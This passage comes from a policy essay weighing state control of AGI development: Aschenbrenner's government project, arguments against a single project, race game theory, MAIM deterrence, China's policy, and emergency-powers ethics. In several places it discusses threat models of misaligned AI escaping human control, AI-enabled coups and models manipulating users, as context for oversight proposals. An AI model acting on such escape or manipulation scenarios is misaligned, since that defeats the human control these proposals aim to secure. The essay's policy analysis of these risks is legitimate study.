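Competition can also make companies more careful. In Forethought's research note on a single Western AGI project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research in order to seem responsible. They may also compete to build safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer. Anthropic gave up government business rather than drop its two restrictions, which shows that a company will sometimes accept a loss for its principles. But even if one company is careful, people are still exposed to the risks that the least careful company takes.

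Premise 2 is therefore plausible, but it supports less than advocates of a state project sometimes suppose. Economists usually propose taxes, subsidies, liability or safety rules for problems like these, and a government can limit pollution without nationalising chemical companies. Government agencies can also mishandle a technology. In the dispute over Claude, the company wanted limits on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon wanted to remove them.

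### Aschenbrenner's government project

The best-known argument for stronger state control is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the approach of superintelligence. Its chapter "IV. The Project" predicts that the US government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner doesn't expect literal nationalisation but doesn't rule it out. He thinks the government might work with the labs as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, through defence contracts or a joint venture with the labs and cloud companies. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. In the table's terms, this is a government-directed merger with private owners still involved.

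Aschenbrenner gives four reasons why a government project is needed, one of which is the chain of command. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon in existence, and thinks its owner might be able to overthrow the US government. By then AI would have replaced most of the lab's employees, so a chief executive wouldn't need their cooperation. Democracies limit the danger from nuclear weapons through elections, courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, rather than by giving many private companies their own arsenals. These checks have survived for centuries. He writes that the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

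Aschenbrenner considers security a sufficient reason for state control on its own. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, has the whole model. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company can withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Researchers would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring and rooms built for handling secrets, and the data centres would need physical protection that only a government can supply. Without these measures, he argues, neither an American lead nor careful safety work would matter, because China or North Korea could run the stolen model with whatever precautions they liked.

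Aschenbrenner's third concern is safety under commercial pressure. The labs might have to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, which would require them all to slow down together. Regulation might achieve this if AI developed gradually, but he expects AI systems to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into one. Officials might then have to decide within days whether ambiguous test results justify a three-month delay, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model. He compares this to fighting a war and doesn't think a regulator could manage it. He isn't confident that a government project could either, but he is confident that start-ups would do worse.

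Finally, he thinks only the government could stabilise relations between states. It would combine the scientists and chips of the democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals, and use AI to strengthen defences against hacking and biological weapons. It would also offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves. He models this offer on the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

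Aschenbrenner says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the project will happen, whether or not it is a good idea. This prediction can't justify state control, since governments do many things they shouldn't. But he also makes a normative claim when he calls the project the only sane option. He connects the two claims by arguing that if the government is going to take over anyway, it should start early, while there is time to secure the labs and organise the project properly.

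Hadshar and Davidson accept this reasoning but deny that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training AGI costs $500 billion and earns $1.2 trillion, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. The government could meet its security needs through contracts with several companies, and competition law works against a monopoly. However, they worry that one project might use AI to improve itself so fast that nobody could catch up. To prevent this, the government could make the leader sell to its rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

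The events of 2026 only partly fit Aschenbrenner's prediction. The government did start treating frontier AI as a matter of national security, as he expected, but it acted against one company at a time and did not merge any companies. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as a set of interventions without clear rules. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that looser export controls don't match the security response Aschenbrenner expected. However, the dates Aschenbrenner gave for the project have not yet passed.

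### What Gladstone's specialists advised

*America's Superintelligence Project* starts from much the same fears and adds practical detail. American intelligence agencies may not spy on American companies but Chinese agencies can, so the Harrises conclude that China may know more about a lab's newest work than Washington does. They also conclude that the United States has no real lead to protect until it secures the labs. They consider data-centre security especially urgent because existing buildings cannot be properly retrofitted. Many components of today's data centres also come from China and could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage.

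They take the danger from the project's own leaders more seriously than Aschenbrenner does. They write that if everything goes well, a handful of people will control the most powerful technology ever made, and an official appointed for four years might have more power than any leader in history. They therefore want checks in place before anyone needs them. Several people would have to approve each major decision, and overseers would talk directly to the researchers instead of relying on managers. If a model were persuasive enough to manipulate its users, nobody on the project would be allowed to consult it alone.

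Most of the energy, defence and security specialists the Harrises consulted, including some in government, didn't think the government would manage the project well day to day, because AI changes faster than a department can move people and money. The Harrises recommend a partnership in which the labs do the technical work and the government supervises it. Investors would keep paying for more capable models in return for a share of the profits, since the government could hardly afford the whole project. Public money would go to security, oversight and research on controlling the models, all of which investors have little reason to fund.

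This division of work follows closely from premise 2, because the state would pay for exactly what the market neglects. It also weakens the case for full public ownership, because its proponents think superintelligence could be near and that Chinese spies are already in the labs. The Harrises say the government should secure the existing labs even if it never starts a national project.

Their plan would also require the United States to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the beginning, because the specialists told them that no secure project could rely on defence alone. The Harrises admit that this could lead to escalation, but they reply that the present course is dangerous too, because China would probably respond to any American company that came close to superintelligence.

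### The case against one project

Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but they expect the gain to be modest because teams within one project can compete with each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. The United States might extend its lead by combining its chips, and so be able to pause when its systems became dangerous. But China might centralise as well, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to stop.

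Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. One project has fewer systems to defend than several and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies would probably try harder and start sooner. Some weaknesses depend on size rather than on the number of projects, because every additional employee or building gives an attacker another way in. They see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several labs, though they say they aren't experts on this.

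The risk of concentrated power is the deciding reason for their tentative verdict against a single project. The public would have less access to advanced AI, and no competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would also be closely tied to the president, which increases the risk of an AI-enabled coup. The government could write rules to limit these dangers, but a project without competitors could later ignore them.

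Hadshar and Davidson's verdict depends partly on their view that misaligned AI is less than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe. They acknowledge that someone who put that risk at 50 per cent might accept more concentrated power to reduce it slightly, and that regulating a young industry is hard. They are more confident that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes government control in almost any form. In June 2026 he distinguished "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, from a "soft" kind that includes equity stakes and profit-sharing. He expects both to damage innovation, politics, American competitiveness and free speech. Officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and companies would put their effort into pleasing those officials.

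Thierer's main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American airline fares and routes. Alfred Kahn, the economist Jimmy Carter put in charge of it in the 1970s, concluded that the board served the airlines so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it, and he helped Congress do so. As a recent example of soft nationalisation, Thierer cites the Trump administration's use of its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He argues that if the government had similar influence over AI companies, it could pressure them over what their models tell people about politics.

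The argument about innovation is unlikely to persuade someone who accepts premise 1. Slower progress would be acceptable if it prevented a catastrophe, and might even be the purpose of the policy. Thierer doesn't compare the harms of government control with the danger of a superintelligence that nobody can stop. His arguments about politics are harder to dismiss, because they concern how a government would use its power, whatever its reason for taking it. For example, a president could speed up a model's release before an election, just as he could keep a steel plant open to please voters.

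### Public ownership from the left

Left-wing supporters of public ownership reply that private control is already political. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) objects that Anthropic would have regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He thinks a private company should have no part in setting such a threshold. He also worries that AI companies are embedding themselves in the government's military and intelligence agencies, which he calls the Security State. Bernie Sanders puts more emphasis on who benefits, as do Schneier and Nathan Sanders in their proposal for national laboratories.

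These concerns point to different degrees of control. The government can share AI profits through a tax or a fund without running a lab. If the public should decide which risks are acceptable, elected legislators can set the limits, as they do for medicines and aircraft. Ackerman's worry about the Security State is the hardest to reconcile with his remedy, because a seized company would belong to the same government as the security agencies. In February that government tried to remove a company's limits on surveillance. Public ownership would answer his worry only if Congress also placed the labs outside the military and gave somebody the power to enforce limits on surveillance.

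### What Aschenbrenner's arguments require

The government could secure three labs without merging them. It could vet their staff, guard their data centres and share intelligence about attacks, much as it already sets secrecy rules for competing defence contractors. Protecting three labs would cost more than protecting one, and experts in this kind of security may be scarce. Those are reasons to limit the number of companies allowed to train the most dangerous models, which the government could do through licences. Aschenbrenner is probably right that companies can't protect themselves from a determined foreign state without help, so his argument supports state-provided security with strict rules for those who receive it.

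Safety requires somebody who can make all American developers slow down at the same time. A licensing body could do this, and Hadshar and Davidson suggest one that would have to approve any attempt to train a significantly more capable model. Aschenbrenner's objection that regulation is too slow looks weaker after June 2026, when the government took two of the world's most advanced models offline within a day by sending a single letter. But it lacked a clear standard and a way to restrict some users without cutting off everyone, and it reversed itself in less than three weeks. Owning the labs would not have solved either problem. Officials would know more about the models if they worked inside a single project, but they could learn much of the same from inspectors stationed in each lab with the right to question researchers in private.

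The chain-of-command argument supports stronger measures. Aschenbrenner notes that private companies help make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one. A lab that trains a superintelligence has the finished system as soon as training ends, so ordinary rules for suppliers would come too late. If such a system were a weapon of that kind, the state would have good reason to take custody of it and to require several people to approve its use. The state could do this without merging the developers, by keeping their models in separate facilities under separate managers. A merger would remove the outsiders best able to notice misuse of a system.

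Stabilising relations between states requires a government, because companies can't sign or enforce treaties, but that government doesn't have to build the technology itself. The United States negotiated limits on the spread of nuclear weapons while private companies built and ran its nuclear power stations. Only Aschenbrenner's plan to pool the chips requires a single project, because the chips can't all work on one training run while competing labs are using them. Berg and Ho's estimate suggests that pooling would bring progress forward by about a year. That would help someone who wants to win a race, provided the rival didn't pool its chips too, but it would give those who mainly fear loss of control about a year less to prevent it.

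## What happens when rival states accept the same argument

If the United States pooled its chips to gain a year, China could pool its own. Officials in Beijing can apply the same stakes argument, fear that the first government with superintelligence would rule the world permanently, and conclude that China needs a crash programme too. An American programme could therefore start a race that would not otherwise happen. Anyone assessing premise 5, that the programme adds less danger than it removes, has to include the danger from rivals' responses.

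### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman develop this objection by granting what supporters of a race believe and working out what else follows. Their argument has six steps:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. States know this, act rationally and put their own survival first.
3. Each state would therefore see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack it.
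4. Losing control of such a powerful system would be disastrous, and a race makes it more likely.
5. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a few people overwhelming power at home.
6. States should therefore prefer that nobody races, and should race only if they expect others to.

Step 3 depends on nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers rarely attack each other because the victim could retaliate. If an American superintelligence could take that ability away, China and Russia would have a reason to strike American data centres or chip factories before the system was ready. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope the fighting stayed limited.

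Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need to either. It might hide its progress, but the project would need enormous data centres, and Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, which would make sense only in a close race, where neither side could spare time for safety. Good security could make an attack more likely, since a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to destroy it.

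Step 4 follows because a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, and such a leap would leave researchers little time to find new methods of control. A race makes this worse by drawing people and computing power away from safety work.

Supporters of a race can't easily answer this argument by expressing doubt about step 1. Someone who thinks a decisive advantage is only 30 per cent likely has less reason to fear these dangers, but also less reason to race. The links between the steps are easier to question. For example, a state might see a rival's project as a mortal threat but be too afraid of nuclear retaliation to attack it.

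### How a race could go wrong

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or help to bring about a loss of control over AI. They are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack deliberately. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. That could change if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They note that in the Cuban missile crisis the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

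War could also start because each of two governments believes that it would win. Governments can count a rival's planes and missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure its AI, so both might make this judgement. A race would encourage armies to automate, perhaps even their decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and leave people less time to correct mistakes in a crisis. It would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. These dangers exist even if step 1 is false, because a government that wrongly fears a first strike may attack first.

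Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, follow an American national project from beginning to end. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to build the means to halt AI development. In their scenario, the government takes growing control of American AI, uses AI to speed up AI research, and seeks enough power to stop dangerous projects everywhere else. They list seven ways it could fail:

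1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or rogue states get hold of dangerous capabilities.
3. The project leads to war or sabotage.
4. Progress stalls because of limits on hardware or software.
5. Humans lose control of misaligned systems.
6. The technology gives no decisive advantage, for example because nuclear deterrence still works.
7. Somebody uses the project to seize power, or political objections prevent the government from using what it has built.

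The project has to avoid all seven failures. If it had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each one, and the chances were independent, it would succeed only 48 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent figure is invented, and the failures are not really independent, since a project that stalls early won't produce a superintelligence that escapes. But a plan to win the race and then make the world safe still needs many things to go right.

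Barnett and Scher also compare the project with leaving AI to lightly regulated companies. They rate the risk of loss of control as high in both cases. They rate the national project as better on misuse, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but worse on war and lock-in. These ratings are their judgements, but anyone who accepts them and mainly fears loss of control has little reason to prefer the project. They do see an advantage in central control, because the project's leaders would have fewer developers to stop if they decided that the work was too dangerous.

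### A game between two states

A simple game with invented numbers helps explain why states might race even if both would regret it. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Each values winning alone at 1, a shared outcome at 0.6, a rival's victory at 0.1 and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both hold back, 20 per cent if one races, and 40 per cent if both race. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins, two states that race are equally likely to win, and two that hold back share the outcome.

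If both states hold back, each can expect 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. If only one races, it can expect 0.80 × 1 = 0.80, and the other can expect 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08. If both race, the average of winning (1) and losing (0.1) is 0.55, so each can expect 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33.

| Our choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Race | **0.80** | **0.33** |

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 0.33, although each would have got 0.57 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does best by racing.

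Now suppose racing is more dangerous, with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe if one state races and a 70 per cent chance if both do.

| Our choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | **0.57** | 0.05 |
| Race | 0.50 | **0.165** |

A state now does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, and still does better by racing if it expects the rival to race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Neither state wants to race, but each may do so for fear that the other will. In this version, holding back is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is at least 62 per cent likely to do the same.

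Katzke and Futerman believe that the real situation is a trust dilemma. With the values above, that is true only if racing alone carries more than a 43 per cent risk of catastrophe, and even the AI safety leaders' median estimate was 25 per cent.

The high threshold comes partly from valuing a rival's victory at 0.1 and a catastrophe at 0, as though the two were almost equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival might see them that way. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build the system, even though doing so risks everyone's lives.

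Anyone who accepts premise 1 should find a catastrophe for humanity much worse than a national defeat. Suppose a state values such a catastrophe at −2 and the chances of it are again 5, 20 and 40 per cent. If the rival holds back, the expected value of holding back is now 0.47, compared with 0.40 for racing. If the rival races, the values are −0.32 and −0.47. Holding back is better in both cases, so giving more weight to the danger to humanity has removed the reason to race.

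An advocate can reply that a rival's victory would bring lock-in and should count as −2 too. The game then becomes a trust dilemma, in which a state should hold back only if it is about 93 per cent sure that its rival will. People who agree about the danger of AI may therefore disagree about racing because they differ on how bad it would be to lose.

### Whether a shared danger restrains anyone

The type of game also depends on how much damage a second attempt adds. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models two players deciding whether to let AI systems design their own successors. Each player gains 1 by going ahead, and each attempt does expected damage *r* to both players. If the damage from two attempts adds up, an *r* of 3/4 gives a prisoner's dilemma, while an *r* of 3/2 makes each player worse off going ahead, whatever the other does. If a second attempt adds no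 damage, an *r* of 3/2 gives a trust dilemma.

Conitzer compares the second case to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Either one's candles could burn it down, so someone whose neighbour has already lit candles gains nothing by sitting in the dark. It would be odd for the neighbours to start with candles lit, and Conitzer suspects that habit best explains why they would. AI developers have always pushed ahead with weaker systems, so everyone expects them to push ahead with dangerous ones.

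Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion for races that have already begun. If the rival will deploy its system anyway and catastrophe would hit both states equally, the risk is the same whether a state races or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice. In the invented game, if the chance of catastrophe were 70 per cent whether one state raced or both did, a state facing a racing rival would compare 0.3 × 0.1 for waiting with 0.3 × 0.55 for racing. Replacing 70 per cent with 10 or 99 per cent would change both results by the same factor, so racing would still look better. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize, to reduce the gain from being first.

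The argument works only if another state joining the race adds little danger and the rival is already committed. Tan contrasts this argument with a model from the research organisation RAND in which states choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether states race depends on how bad each thinks a loss of control would be. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The paper's model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and expresses the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states with good information and a winner who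 takes everything, the formulas give a race if that multiple is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states face a trust dilemma, in which each should pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. Above 8.9 each should pause whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a government could make restraint easier by convincing its rival that losing would not mean subjugation.

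Restraint can also be easier when states have time to respond to what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race in the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. At intermediate risk the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk only keeping pace is stable. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its competitor reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

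A government cannot use these models to determine which game it is in. But they undermine the common claim that a race is inevitable because every state gains by racing whatever its rivals do. This holds only for some levels of risk and some beliefs about what losing would mean.

### Replies from supporters of a race

Aschenbrenner replies that an American lead would give the country time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan assumes China would not attack first, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

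In Roussel and colleagues' model, with their settings for well-informed rivals, pausing alone cuts a leader's chance of winning from 88 per cent, when both states race, to 62 per cent. The leader may still prefer to pause if it fears a catastrophe enough, while the state behind keeps racing because that is its best hope of catching up. A lead gives a state time, as Aschenbrenner says, but if the laggard goes on to win, the world gets the laggard's less safe system.

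Other supporters of a race object that unilateral restraint would let a less careful state determine the outcome. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that pausing alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The invented game supports this objection, since holding back while the rival races is the worst result in both tables. It is a good argument against an unconditional pause, but not against an offer to hold back as long as the rival does.

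The objection also assumes that the rival would be less careful. If both states are equally careless, joining a race makes a catastrophe more likely, raising the chance from 20 to 40 per cent in the first version of the game. A state may have good national reasons to accept that risk, but it can't say that it is racing to protect humanity.

A state can also safely share solutions to AI alignment on its own. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing them with everyone, because no government gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A very large programme of safety research could follow this example without threatening anyone. The objection that rivals will respond in kind therefore only slightly weakens the scale conclusion when the money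 goes to safety or defence, but it is much more serious when a programme aims to build superintelligence first.

The last reply is that verification may fail, so no state can be sure its rival is holding back. Katzke and Futerman answer that in a trust dilemma a state doesn't have to be sure. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then expect to do better by cooperating if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to cooperate. They add that a superintelligence project would need large data centres that other countries could easily observe.

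Their 11 per cent comes from payoffs that make a race ten times worse than restraint, whereas the payoffs used earlier gave 62 or 93 per cent. Finding out what a data centre is doing is also much harder than seeing it from outside, and Barnett and Scher list how to do so as an open research question. Inspectors who get close enough to find out may learn military secrets, which is one reason arms control treaties are rare. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Verification therefore looks most promising while training still needs enormous data centres.

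### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang describe an alternative that requires less trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state wouldn't try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project. Rivals could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They say that states already have the means and the motive to threaten each other's projects, and that governments could build a stable system of deterrence on this.

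In the first version of the game, racing alone yields 0.80. Suppose the rival has a 50 per cent chance of wrecking a lone racer's project, which would leave that state with 0.1. Racing alone then yields only 0.45 on average, less than the 0.57 from mutual restraint, so deterrence removes the incentive to race against a restrained rival and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

But if better security cuts the rival's chance of success to 25 per cent, racing alone yields 0.625 and becomes tempting again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue similarly in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either nuclear power would carry out such a threat against the other.

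Barnett and Scher point out that the conditions for success are narrow. Security has to be strong enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, yet weak enough for other governments to observe the projects and sabotage them. Each government also has to notice a forbidden project and respond before it succeeds. They suggest that states could improve the odds by allowing more monitoring or dismantling some data centres. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to limit missile defences that might have weakened nuclear deterrence.

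These conditions conflict with the case for a secure national project. Aschenbrenner and Gladstone's specialists want American labs that Chinese intelligence can't penetrate. Such labs would also be much harder to sabotage, so a government that built them couldn't expect deterrence to restrain its project.

MAIM also protects less against loss of control than against domination by a rival. Barnett and Scher note that even if the United States and China stopped seeking power over each other, both might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. Threats of sabotage might slow AI development, but someone would still have to use the extra time to make AI safe.

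### What China appears to be doing

The case for an American race to superintelligence depends heavily on what China will do. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were racing. They see none of the extreme secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Some may believe it, while others may benefit from exaggerating it.

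The essay on nationalisation in The Cairo Review describes China's approach to AI in 2026 as state steering. The government's "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI through industry, services, science and public administration. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan covers government purchases of computing services, model evaluation and AI risk management. Officials have urged large state-owned companies to invest more in computing. Together these plans are a large public effort, but they look more like industrial policy than a Manhattan Project.

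Beijing has good reasons not to take over China's AI labs. It can already influence them through licences, data rules, contracts and access to computing power, and a takeover might drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs who made them successful. The essay also finds no evidence that the labs are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China.

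Some evidence, however, suggests that China may be committed to a race. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. That is a company's plan, but the government could support it or take it over. A secret state programme may also exist. The public evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that China is already committed to a race, as Tan's argument requires, but it hardly justifies 93 per cent confidence that China will hold back.

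Chinese officials have clearer evidence of American intentions, since the White House openly says it aims to win a race for superintelligence. According to the essay, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's safety commitments override national security. The essay predicts that Beijing will see the June restrictions on Fable 5 in much the same way, rather than as a safety measure. When the heads of American labs compare AI to nuclear weapons, people in Beijing may take this as a statement of government policy.

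American policy is less consistent than this suggests. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and now allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a race for survival. Many American analysts, in turn, misread China by treating its steering of private labs as if it were nationalisation. Each government can then mistake the other's supervision of companies for a military programme. The two countries discussed a dialogue on frontier AI at a summit in Beijing in May, and Rendall and colleagues expect it to be more useful for handling crises than for limiting weapons.

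The form of an American programme therefore matters as well as its size. Barnett and Scher expect private development with light regulation to alarm China less than a full military project would. Grants to many laboratories for safety research would probably alarm it less still, even if they cost as much as the Manhattan Project. Merging the leading labs under the government would alarm it more. The essay in The Cairo Review lists the conditions under which Beijing might take firmer control of its own labs. Perhaps the most important is evidence that American labs have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies. An American merger that sped up AI could provide that evidence and so give Beijing a reason to take firmer control.

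## Emergency reasoning and exceptional powers

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence may want, besides a large budget, to seize companies, hide its research from Congress or sabotage foreign data centres. Laws and moral rules forbid much of this in normal times. Leaders who want to set such rules aside often say that survival is at stake. Political scientists have studied how these claims persuade people, and philosophers have asked when, if ever, they justify breaking the rules.

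### Presenting an issue as a threat to survival

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their definition, a speaker wins support for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*). A threat is "existential" if it endangers the existence of whatever the speaker wants to protect, such as a country, a currency or a way of life. The word is therefore much broader here than in Bostrom's or Ord's work.

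The theory is about persuasion, so a speaker can securitise a real danger or an imaginary one. Stritzel (2007) explains that it concentrates on the speech, the speaker and the audience. The audience decides whether the attempt succeeds. If it rejects the claim, the speaker has made only a "securitising move", according to another article in E-International Relations. The US-China commission's call for a race to AGI is arguably an example, since Congress has not created the programme the commission asked for.

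The political theorist Rita Floyd rejects the requirement that an audience approve. In her view, it is enough for the speaker to act and cite the threat as justification. Her version fits the events of June 2026 better, because the Commerce Department used a private letter to take two AI models offline before the public could accept or reject anything.

The remedy also depends on whom a speaker chooses to protect. A threat to the nation seems to call for building the technology before a rival does, while a threat to humanity seems to call for a limit that applies to everyone. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to eliminate plausible threats to humanity during the twentieth century because appeals to national security repeatedly prevailed over appeals to the security of humanity.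 In 1946, for example, the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but the talks failed and both superpowers built up their nuclear arsenals.

The essay also disputes Aschenbrenner's claim that he is only predicting a government AGI project. It argues that describing the world as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. Aschenbrenner could reply that a prediction may be correct even if it influences events. But if his own essay helped persuade officials that a race was unavoidable, the race that followed would be poor evidence that he was right.

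Speaking for humanity doesn't guarantee restraint either. In an earlier article, Sears proposed a framework for the survival of humanity as an alternative to both national security and "human security". Hobson and Corry (2023) examine that framework in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, whose subtitle expresses their worry. Nobody has elected a representative of humanity, so a government or company that claims the role answers to no one for how it uses that position.

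*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* recommends handling AI through ordinary policymaking and risk management, on the grounds that this would produce more cooperative and lasting policies. Ordinary policymaking may be slow, but it can still support large programmes. Congress paid for Apollo through normal yearly budgets, so a large programme doesn't require exceptional powers. Advocates usually appeal to an emergency when they want control, secrecy or force.

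Once an audience accepts that survival is at stake, it may prefer a stronger remedy than the speaker had in mind. AI executives had asked for regulation, but in June 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised President Trump on AI, remarked that the labs' own warnings invite nationalisation. If executives say their product could be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, people may reasonably ask why a private company owns it. Ackerman used this reasoning to argue for seizing the companies. Remarks like Sacks's also give labs a reason to say less about the dangers they find.

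### Walzer's supreme emergency

The American philosopher Michael Walzer asked when a threat to survival justifies doing something otherwise forbidden. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he defends the rule that armies may never deliberately kill civilians, but allows one possible exception, which he calls a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and extraordinarily grave, well beyond an ordinary military defeat.

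Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. In 1940 and 1941 Britain had few allies, a Nazi victory seemed near, and bombers were almost the only weapon that could reach Germany. Walzer thinks the bombing may have been permissible then. But most of the German civilians killed in the raids died later, after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and the emergency had passed. He also condemns the atomic bombing of Japan, because Japan in 1945 posed no comparable threat. He believes that even in a true emergency, leaders who break the rule against attacking civilians are still guilty of breaking it.

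The dangers of advanced AI could meet Walzer's test of gravity. Extinction or a permanent world dictatorship would be at least as bad as the Nazi victory he had in mind, but a temporary Chinese lead would not. An advocate therefore has to say which of these dangers is the emergency.

It is harder to judge whether the danger from AI is imminent. In the summer of 1940 the German army had visibly reached the Channel, but nobody has yet seen an AI system that is about to escape human control permanently. Christiano warns that such a system could come very soon, but the AI safety leaders' risk estimates covered the whole period to 2100.

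Walzer's tests also differ from an expected-value calculation, in which a large enough loss makes up for a small probability. Under his tests, a distant danger is not an emergency, however grave it is. Someone could therefore accept everything Jones says about spending on AI safety and still deny that there is an emergency.

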